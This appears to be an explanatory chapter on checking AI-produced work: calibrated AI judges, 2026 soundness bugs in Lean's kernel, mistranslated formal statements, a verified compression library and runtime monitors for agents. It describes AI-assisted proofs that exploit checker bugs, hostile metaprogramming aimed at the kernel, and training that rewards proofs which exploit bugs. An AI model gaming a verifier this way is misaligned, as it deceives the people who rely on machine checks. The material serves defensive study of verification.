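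The upper limit matters when data are scarce. If 200 verdicts pass the threshold and the target is 80% agreement, 95% confidence allows at most 30 disagreements, so the observed agreement must be at least 85%. The extra five points allow for the chance that the sample was lucky. With no disagreements, the calculation reduces to the 3/e rule. Unlike the guarantee for conformal filters, this one accounts for an unlucky calibration set, because the builder sets the acceptable chance of missing the target.

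When the first judge isn't confident, the system passes the comparison to a stronger and more expensive model with its own confidence threshold. If no model is confident, the system withholds the verdict, and a person can decide instead. On a subset of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The system, which used models as small as Mistral-7B, guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict on almost 80% of the comparisons.

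At those rates, 1,000 comparisons would give about 800 automatic verdicts and leave about 200 cases for people. Up to 160 of the automatic verdicts would differ from the human choice, so overall agreement would be at least 84% if the people's decisions count as right. People would judge four-fifths fewer comparisons, which is valuable for comparing chatbots, but an error rate near one in five would be unacceptable for approving payments. A stricter target would raise the threshold and send more cases to people, and for some tasks no threshold might meet it.

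Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee truth. It may be the best thing to measure for preferences, but human labels on factual questions can be wrong, and a judge calibrated on them will learn to be confident where people are confidently mistaken. The cases that reach human reviewers are likely to be ones on which people disagree, so a single reviewer's decision doesn't show which answer is right.

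Escalation sends people only the cases the models are unsure about, so confident mistakes never reach them. If the questions change after calibration, such mistakes can become common without anyone noticing. The builder can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the released verdicts. For a system meant to be nearly free of errors, checking 100 sampled verdicts a day for 30 days and finding no mistakes would support an upper limit of one error per 1,000 verdicts for that month.

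## Bugs in the Lean proof checker in 2026

A proof checker tests every step of an argument against the rules of logic, rather than counting errors in a sample of answers. A correct checker therefore never accepts a false theorem, however many proofs an AI submits. Lean is the most popular checker for AI-written proofs. In 2026, AI agents used it to produce proofs too long for anyone to read, and AI models also found ways to make it accept false proofs.

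### How the kernel checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. It treats a statement as a type, which is a label for a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data with that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose an author applies such a function, h, to p, which is meant to be a proof of P. The result, written h p, should be a proof of Q. A program can confirm this by checking that p has the type that h takes as input. If p proves some other statement, the types don't match and the program rejects h p.

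A program called the kernel makes these comparisons. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book for people who write kernels, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct terms in Lean's logic and check them. Authors rarely write long terms by hand. They use tactics, programs that search for a proof and produce the term, or they ask an AI to write the proof. Lean's reference manual points out that a bug in a tactic can't make the system unsound, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same is true of a mistake by an AI, so the trusted base includes the kernel but not the author of the proof.

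### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The agents used a shared graph of theorem statements to see which results depended on which, and they could build on a theorem without reading its proof. The only mathematical guidance from a person was an occasional instruction about what to prove soon. The proof has 13 million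 lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

One person would need about 18 working years to read the proof at ten seconds a line, but nobody has to, because the kernel has checked every step. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof, and the kernel checked those lines as strictly as the rest.

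People still need to inspect the theorem's statement and the axioms, which the proof assumes to be true. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but a match doesn't establish that the formal statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

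### Proofs that attack the checker

All this depends on the kernel having no soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug makes every theorem suspect, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Someone who gets the kernel to accept a contradiction can then prove Fermat's Last Theorem, or its negation, in a few lines.

An honest author is unlikely to trigger a soundness bug. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, a feature called metaprogramming that mathematicians use to add notation and tactics. A hostile author can use it to pass malformed definitions directly to the kernel or to interfere with the kernel's memory. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs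 as malicious.

For such proofs, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's programs can reach, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then checks that the proof establishes the stated theorem, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. According to Lean's documentation, the tool's assumptions include that nothing escapes the sandbox and that the kernel is correct. Users can also turn on nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, so that only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

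### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's release notes (2026) describe the effect as limited because such a program already had more direct ways to cheat and comparator kept it separate from the kernel.

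Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive searches have found no exception. Kumar's proof passed Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, but it was invalid.

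de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the result to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain data type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version had a gap in a different test. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted into the place that Lean's kernel never inspected.

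On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. This time comparator gave no protection by itself, because the fault was still present after the export. In their notes on the fix, the developers therefore urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Nanoda's own bug had been public for a week, and its current version rejected the proof.

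Using two checkers gives much less protection than it had seemed to against an author who is looking for gaps, even if the checkers' errors are independent. Someone who knows of one gap in each checker can write a proof that passes both every time. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared mistakes, but the checkers don't need to share one, because a single proof can exploit a different mistake in each.

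The second checker still made the false proof harder to produce, since the proof required two bugs instead of one, but it is unclear how much harder. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had only just become strong enough to find the kernel's bug. If so, finding two bugs will also become easier as models improve.

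### The search in August

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, then looked for more faults. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and the search led to six further repairs. According to Lean's notes for the release of 10 August 2026, three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and the other two had no known effect on soundness. One of the three confirmed bugs could also get past comparator if the user hadn't turned on another kernel.

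Together with the two bugs from July, that makes five confirmed soundness bugs fixed in less than three weeks. By contrast, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its release history, according to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying Lean's kernel. That record is weaker evidence than it once seemed, because nobody had searched Lean 3 with AI models like these. None of the six mistakes that Selsam's search found would have got past nanoda, unlike the Collatz proof.

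On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents had written the Fermat proof from 7 to 17 August. However, Lean can export complete proofs, so anyone can check them later with a repaired kernel instead of relying on the one that first accepted them.

Some faults lay outside the kernel. In April, *Who Watches the Watchers* reported a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reading files. The security company Trail of Bits later found a basic text function whose compiled version could give a different result from its logical definition. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses the resulting contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as correct. The kernel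 was not at fault, because the proof relied on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records this reliance as an extra axiom, so anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth one next to the three standard ones.

### Four more kernels

In October, the developers made it much easier to recheck proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down build of the official kernel. A stricter mode adds four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if something corrupts its memory. The table shows what each can catch and which faults it could still miss.

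| Checker | What it can catch | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, run separately | Interference by programs in the proof file | Any bug in the kernel |
| Official kernel with hardened memory | Memory corruption | Mistakes in the kernel's logic |
| nanoda | Programming mistakes in the official kernel | Its own mistakes, or a flaw in Lean's rules |
| lean4lean | Mistakes in the official kernel that it did not copy | Mistakes that it did copy |
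| con-leche | Programming mistakes in the other kernels | Faults in Lean's compiler or runtime |
| con-ron | Faults in Lean's compiler or runtime | Faults in Rust's compiler or runtime |

Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because its code for the data types involved is a translation of the official kernel's code. Following the official kernel closely is also useful, because lean4lean's author, Mario Carneiro, is building a proof that the kernel's method obeys Lean's rules. In July, that proof did not yet cover those data types. De Moura writes that completing it would have exposed the bug, and in October he expected the work to be finished within a few months.

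Con-leche already has such a proof, which Claude wrote along with the kernel under close supervision by Breitner. It shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation that makes them all true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's checking method can't accept one. Unlike any number of tests, the proof covers every possible input, including one from a hostile author who knows the program perfectly. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about a third fewer instructions than the official kernel.

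There is a circularity here, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This would be a problem only if the official kernel had wrongly accepted that particular proof, which is much less likely than wrongly accepting some proof somewhere. Other kernels can check the proof too. Kiota, which its developer wrote from scratch in Rust, accepts con-leche's code and proofs in under three minutes, according to Lean's results page for kiota.

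A proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the machine code that runs. The compiler might introduce an error, or the runtime might miscalculate with very large numbers. To address this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method. To get past both checkers, a faulty proof would have to exploit a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's. De Moura considers that very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible.

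The kernels also depend on the same mathematics. Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when a certain set theory is, one that consists of the standard axioms of mathematics plus the assumption that there are infinitely many of a kind of very large set. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove a stronger result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that Lean and this set theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which include Fermat's theorem and the Collatz conjecture. If the set theory contained a contradiction, con-leche's guarantee would fail, and running more kernels wouldn't help. The bugs in 2026 were all mistakes in software and gave no reason to suspect a contradiction.

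### Whether the design is at fault

De Moura argues for confidence in Lean on the grounds that the Collatz bug was a programming error and didn't affect Lean's logic. A false proof had to get past two separately written programs, and up-to-date software rejected it. He also opposes restricting metaprogramming, which some people proposed after the bug, because a hostile author could bypass the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by altering memory. Soundness therefore can't depend on stopping authors from building bad proofs, and the kernel has to reject them in its own process.

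Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel is too big. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts Lean with HOL Light and HOL4, whose kernels contain only a few basic rules. These systems construct recursive data types from those rules, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson concedes that deriving everything from basic rules is exhausting and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. For the greatest security, he recommends Candle, a version of HOL Light that its developers have proved correct.

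Paulson also has little faith in independent checkers. The HOL systems don't need to store complete proofs, because their programming language lets only the kernel's rules create a theorem. Lean stores them so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. On 30 July, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

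Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other mistakes. This weakens that argument but doesn't entirely refute it, because those mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a false theorem that someone had tried to publish. Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is stronger. Checking complicated rules takes complicated code, and con-leche's proof has to make up for that. The developers seem to accept part of this criticism, since one contributor, Arthur Adjedj, is designing simpler kernels.

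But storing proofs has an advantage when the author is hostile, because an independent program can check a stored proof without running any of the author's code. In a system that doesn't store proofs, the author's program runs alongside the kernel, and security depends on the programming language keeping the two apart.

### A bet on the next false proof

In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether better checking will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof claims a significant result, passes comparator, survives at least 48 hours of discussion among experienced Lean users and turns out to be flawed. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly wrong statement. The Collatz proof wouldn't have counted, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the trick.

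Max expects to win because developers have good reason to train models on Lean, where they can check success automatically. Such training rewards a proof that exploits a bug as much as a real proof, just as training on faulty unit tests rewards code that exploits their faults. Max says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs by deliberately searching for them or found some when a model was trying to cheat.

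Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice. Exploits tend to be brittle, and experts can examine an exported proof in many ways without running its author's code. For instance, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He worries most about long proofs, because a small exploit is much harder to find in 100 million lines.

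De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion. If checking time grows in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines, based on its speed on Mathlib's 2.5 million. Current tools would also have to recheck everything after every change. De Moura says that they don't scale to developments of this size and that the Lean FRO is working on checking only what has changed.

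Many AI-written proofs have not yet had even the existing checks. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. This is weak evidence for Lean, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that AI-generated Lean code is a valuable sign of correctness only after certain tests, and that nobody has yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

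## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a kernel with no bugs certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that no withdrawal can overdraw a bank account. She states the theorem as "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero" and declares both amounts as natural numbers, Lean's type for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean accepts a one-line proof. It would accept the same proof if the program let customers withdraw any amount, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. With a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3, Lean calculates 2 − 3 = 0. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the program prevents overdrafts. If she had declared the amounts as integers, 2 − 3 would be −1, and the proof would fail unless the program blocked withdrawals larger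 than the balance.

Lean has conventions like this because a function must return some value for every input of its type. For the same reason, 2/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0.

A theorem can also be empty because its hypotheses contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. An early Lean version of one problem concerned the smallest period N of a sequence, meaning the smallest positive number of places you can shift the sequence without changing it. The hypotheses required that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No positive N could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive a contradiction and prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

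A mistranslation that makes a statement false is less dangerous, because no proof of the statement will compile. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the requirement that the numbers be positive, and it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove it wastes the prover's time, but the failure is visible. The harmful mistakes leave a statement that is true but weaker than the one people wanted.

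### Faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to measure how well AI proves theorems. Counting forks and later versions, the five sets have 13 variants and 10,318 problems. The team wrote programs that search each statement for risky patterns, such as a division. When a program finds one, it tries to prove the condition that would make the pattern safe, for instance that the divisor isn't zero, and warns only if it fails.

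The search produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, because the condition may hold for a reason the programs couldn't detect. In 398 cases, the programs produced a certificate that a machine can check, such as specific numbers that disprove the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses conflict.

Neither figure is an error rate. The variants overlap, so the same fault can count several times. A language model also reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, and dismissed 35% of them. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, and most of those 208 appear to be axioms rather than mistranslations. The other 12 variants have 190 certified faults in 9,993 problems, or about 2%.

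These programs can't detect when a statement omits half of the original question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also asked language models to compare 92 Lean statements with their originals, checking each for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It detected missing conditions better than mistranslated goals.

Specialists can misjudge these cases too. The audit lists finite dimensionality as an essential condition missing from the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, so the Lean version is a true and more general theorem.

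The faults distort scores in both directions. The team corrected 20 unprovable problems with certified faults. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had been lowering their scores. In another benchmark, ProofNet, people had corrected statements that were weaker than the textbook exercises they came from. The provers' pass rates fell on the corrected version, so those faults had been raising scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total score doesn't show that the individual results are sound.

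### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a solution that develops a singularity, or "blows up". Whether such a solution exists was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI then released a paper and the Lean code, and said it would not claim the $1 million prize.

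The release involves three separate claims. The first is the formal theorem, which is proved because Lean has checked it. The second is that the written argument, in ordinary mathematical prose, is correct lemma by lemma. The third is that the written argument matches the Lean code, so that checking the code also checks the paper.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) dispute only whether the Lean code matches the written mathematics. They accept that the code shows that the theorem is correct, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

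In their simplest example of how the match can fail, the theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty written proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and assumes that neither factor can be negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean has checked a proof of the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong. An AI that revises its code until it compiles has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument, because the test is only whether the code proves the statement.

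Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. The first concerns an equation on a torus, a surface on which each coordinate wraps around. The paper's Lemma 8.6 controls m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the source term. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result.

The stronger bound isn't hard to check by hand. Write the source as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k:

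1. If m + 4 derivatives are bounded, each wave's size is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Solving the equation multiplies this by at most a constant times (1 + |k|), according to an earlier estimate in the paper.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³.

In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency of size near |k| grows in proportion to |k|, so their combined contribution shrinks like 1/|k|² and the total is finite. The paper's bound holds as long as the earlier estimate does. The Lean proof uses a cruder sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. This weaker bound was evidently enough for the rest of the code.

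The second mismatch is in a lemma showing that two solutions must be identical. Both versions bound a term involving the pressure, but Lean's bound also depends on the size of the gradient of the difference between the two flows. To prove its bound, the paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express pressure in terms of velocity, whereas the Lean proof combines a simpler special case with another inequality. Perhaps the agents found the special case easier to formalise.

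So the charge of mismatch is right, but neither case exposes an error in the paper. Both are changes that a mathematician might make when rewriting a proof with different tools. They do show that checking the code in Lean can't replace a referee's reading of the paper, which is the main argument of Bastounis and colleagues. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can't cite that Lean theorem as a machine check of the version with m + 4 derivatives.

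OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It describes the contents of its code repository as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. If "results" means only the main theorems, this description allows for proving them by a different route, but if it includes the lemmas, the description is inaccurate.

The distinction matters more when the code comes before the explanation. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the Navier–Stokes papers used Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable form. Until someone has checked the explanation, mathematicians may know that the theorem is true without a reliable account of why.

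### A limit on perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about translating mathematics into a formal language. A faithful translator must sometimes refuse, because a text may refer to a number that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook gives an equation containing n and several unknowns. The textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

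If the equation is x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no N and r is meaningless. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

To avoid this in every case, a translator would have to determine whether N exists. The proof that it can't uses a known result that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even with a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any given program stops on a given input. More elaborate definitions make the task harder without limit,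 so the paper describes faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes reports that it can't tell. Such a translator could state the existence of N as a separate claim and continue only once it had a proof. It would translate fewer texts, but without this error. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. The theorem also doesn't explain the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, which didn't involve undefined numbers.

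### What to ask of a proof "checked in Lean"

Xena's post of November 2026 sets out questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. The first is whether the main statement in the code matches the one in the paper. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

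A formal statement is easy to check against the intended one when it's two lines long and uses definitions from Mathlib, which people have reviewed carefully. Checking is much harder when the definitions are new. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October, is a more extreme case. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the Lean statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At ten seconds a line, reading those would take almost 16 hours. The post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which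 belong to no regular family.

According to Xena, the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as adding an unwanted group to the list or defining "simple" in a way that excludes some simple groups.

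The next test is whether the code compiles, which takes a powerful computer for a large project. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Small projects can fail this test too. Rute (2025) warned in the Lean community's online chat that proofs by cranks and AI often don't compile at all.

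A reader also needs to know what the proof assumes. Rute doesn't rule out extra axioms entirely, and a project can have good reasons to take published results as given. In *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved part of a conjecture about a class of curved spaces. Their Lean version takes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. If one were false as stated in Lean, the theorem would still compile but might never apply to anything, as with the CombiBench problem. Daura Serrano and colleagues describe the code as a partial formalisation and an additional check, and they say they checked all the mathematical arguments themselves.

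### Checking the translation

Back-translation is a common way to look for mistranslations. One language model turns the Lean statement into English without seeing the original, and another compares the result with the original. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) combine this with a direct comparison by a language model and two mechanical checks. They developed the method while translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean.

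One mechanical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. This can catch a wrong sign but may miss a formula that fails only at a few isolated points. The other tests for empty theorems by replacing the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and recompiling. If the proof still compiles, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

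Mei and Douglas added the second check after back-translation failed to expose a contradiction. In an early statement about the points where certain functions are zero, one hypothesis required a list of these zeros to be complete and another put them in order. The English version looked faithful, but the two hypotheses could not both hold. A reader who compares a statement with its source one condition at a time can easily miss such a conflict.

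They tested the combination on statements that others had labelled correct or incorrect, and on their own set, which included deliberate errors. The table compares the combination with GPT-5.5 judging the statements alone. The percentages in the middle two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Statements | Check | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted | Accepted ones that were incorrect |
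|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work on functions | Combined | 54.9% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 82.4% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | Combined | 61.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 88.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | Combined | 85.3% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 92.0% | 12.7% | 14.8% |

On the first set, passing the combined check multiplies the odds that a statement is correct by about 32, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5.5 alone. But the combined check accepted 50 fewer correct statements as well as 23 fewer incorrect ones. On Beyond Compilation, it accepted 66 fewer correct statements and 7 fewer incorrect ones. Rejecting more correct statements is acceptable if an expert reviews the rejections, as happens in Mei and Douglas's own project, but a fully automatic system would discard a lot of correct work.

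Some of the rejections may also have been right. When experts reviewed the method's warnings, they found 61 defects among the statements that Beyond Compilation had labelled correct. They found another 205 among 617 unlabelled statements from research projects, all of which Mei and Douglas had assumed to be correct.

A second AI can also search for faults adversarially. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in a particular part of the Navier–Stokes proof and asked it to point out any discrepancies. It found each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, and the researchers confirmed both by comparing the text and the code in detail. Checking a named lemma for discrepancies is easier than searching a whole project, and the GPT-5.2 results suggest that such searches can produce many false alarms.

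An AI can also expose faults in a statement by trying to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a suspiciously simple proof. The Lean version of the problem was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until then.

However, review by AI is not enough by itself. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon disputed this. Meta's paper claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but one user couldn't find any without a fatal error.

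Bastounis and colleagues object that back-translation only moves the problem, because someone still has to confirm that the English matches both the code and the original argument. This objection is serious for certifying a whole paper, since every lemma needs both comparisons. It matters less for certifying one theorem, because an expert can read a short final statement directly. The task is then to keep that statement short and build it from definitions that others have already checked.

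### A verified compression library

Verified software has the same gap between what people prove and what they want. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved properties of it in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

That guarantee is useful but narrower than it looks. A pair of functions that did nothing would also satisfy it, since the data would come back unchanged, although other proofs in lean-zip cover parts of the compression format. The theorem also applies only to data that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send a file made another way.

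kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code wouldn't look too safe to be worth attacking, and gave it to a Claude agent. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run software on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, they ran the code more than 105 million times.

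They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, including the compression and decompression functions that the proofs cover. But a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program. The file's header listed the size of its compressed data as several exabytes, and the part of lean-zip that opens archives tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program first compares the size in the header with the actual size of the file. Lean-zip's archive reader lacked this check, and the proofs did not expose the problem because the agents had proved nothing about that part of the program.

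The other bug was the memory error in Lean's runtime that became known in April. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but a 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file specified exactly that size, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far more data than would fit. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

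kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a compiler with verified parts. Random testing found no bugs in the verified optimisation steps but did find some in the unverified front end. In lean-zip, both bugs began with the same unchecked number in a file header. If the archive reader had compared it with the size of the file, neither file would have caused harm there, although the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs.

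## Fixed rules on what an AI agent may do

The size check missing from lean-zip's archive reader is an example of a fixed rule. A program can apply it without knowing whether the rest of the file is correct. Such rules are especially useful when a language model works as an agent, calling software tools to issue refunds, change bookings or edit databases. A short program can test each action against such rules before it happens, even though nobody can prove in advance that the agent will make good decisions.

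### Simplex

Control engineers have long had to use software too complex to verify. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a way to do this safely, called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller runs the system while a simple, verified monitor watches it. If the next command could make the system unsafe, the monitor hands control to a less capable but verified controller.

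In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

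A monitor for an aircraft may be able to check whether the simple controller could still recover after a command, even though it usually can't determine whether the command is the best one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but it is no longer recoverable because it needs about 40 metres to stop. The monitor has to act earlier, while the car is still recoverable.

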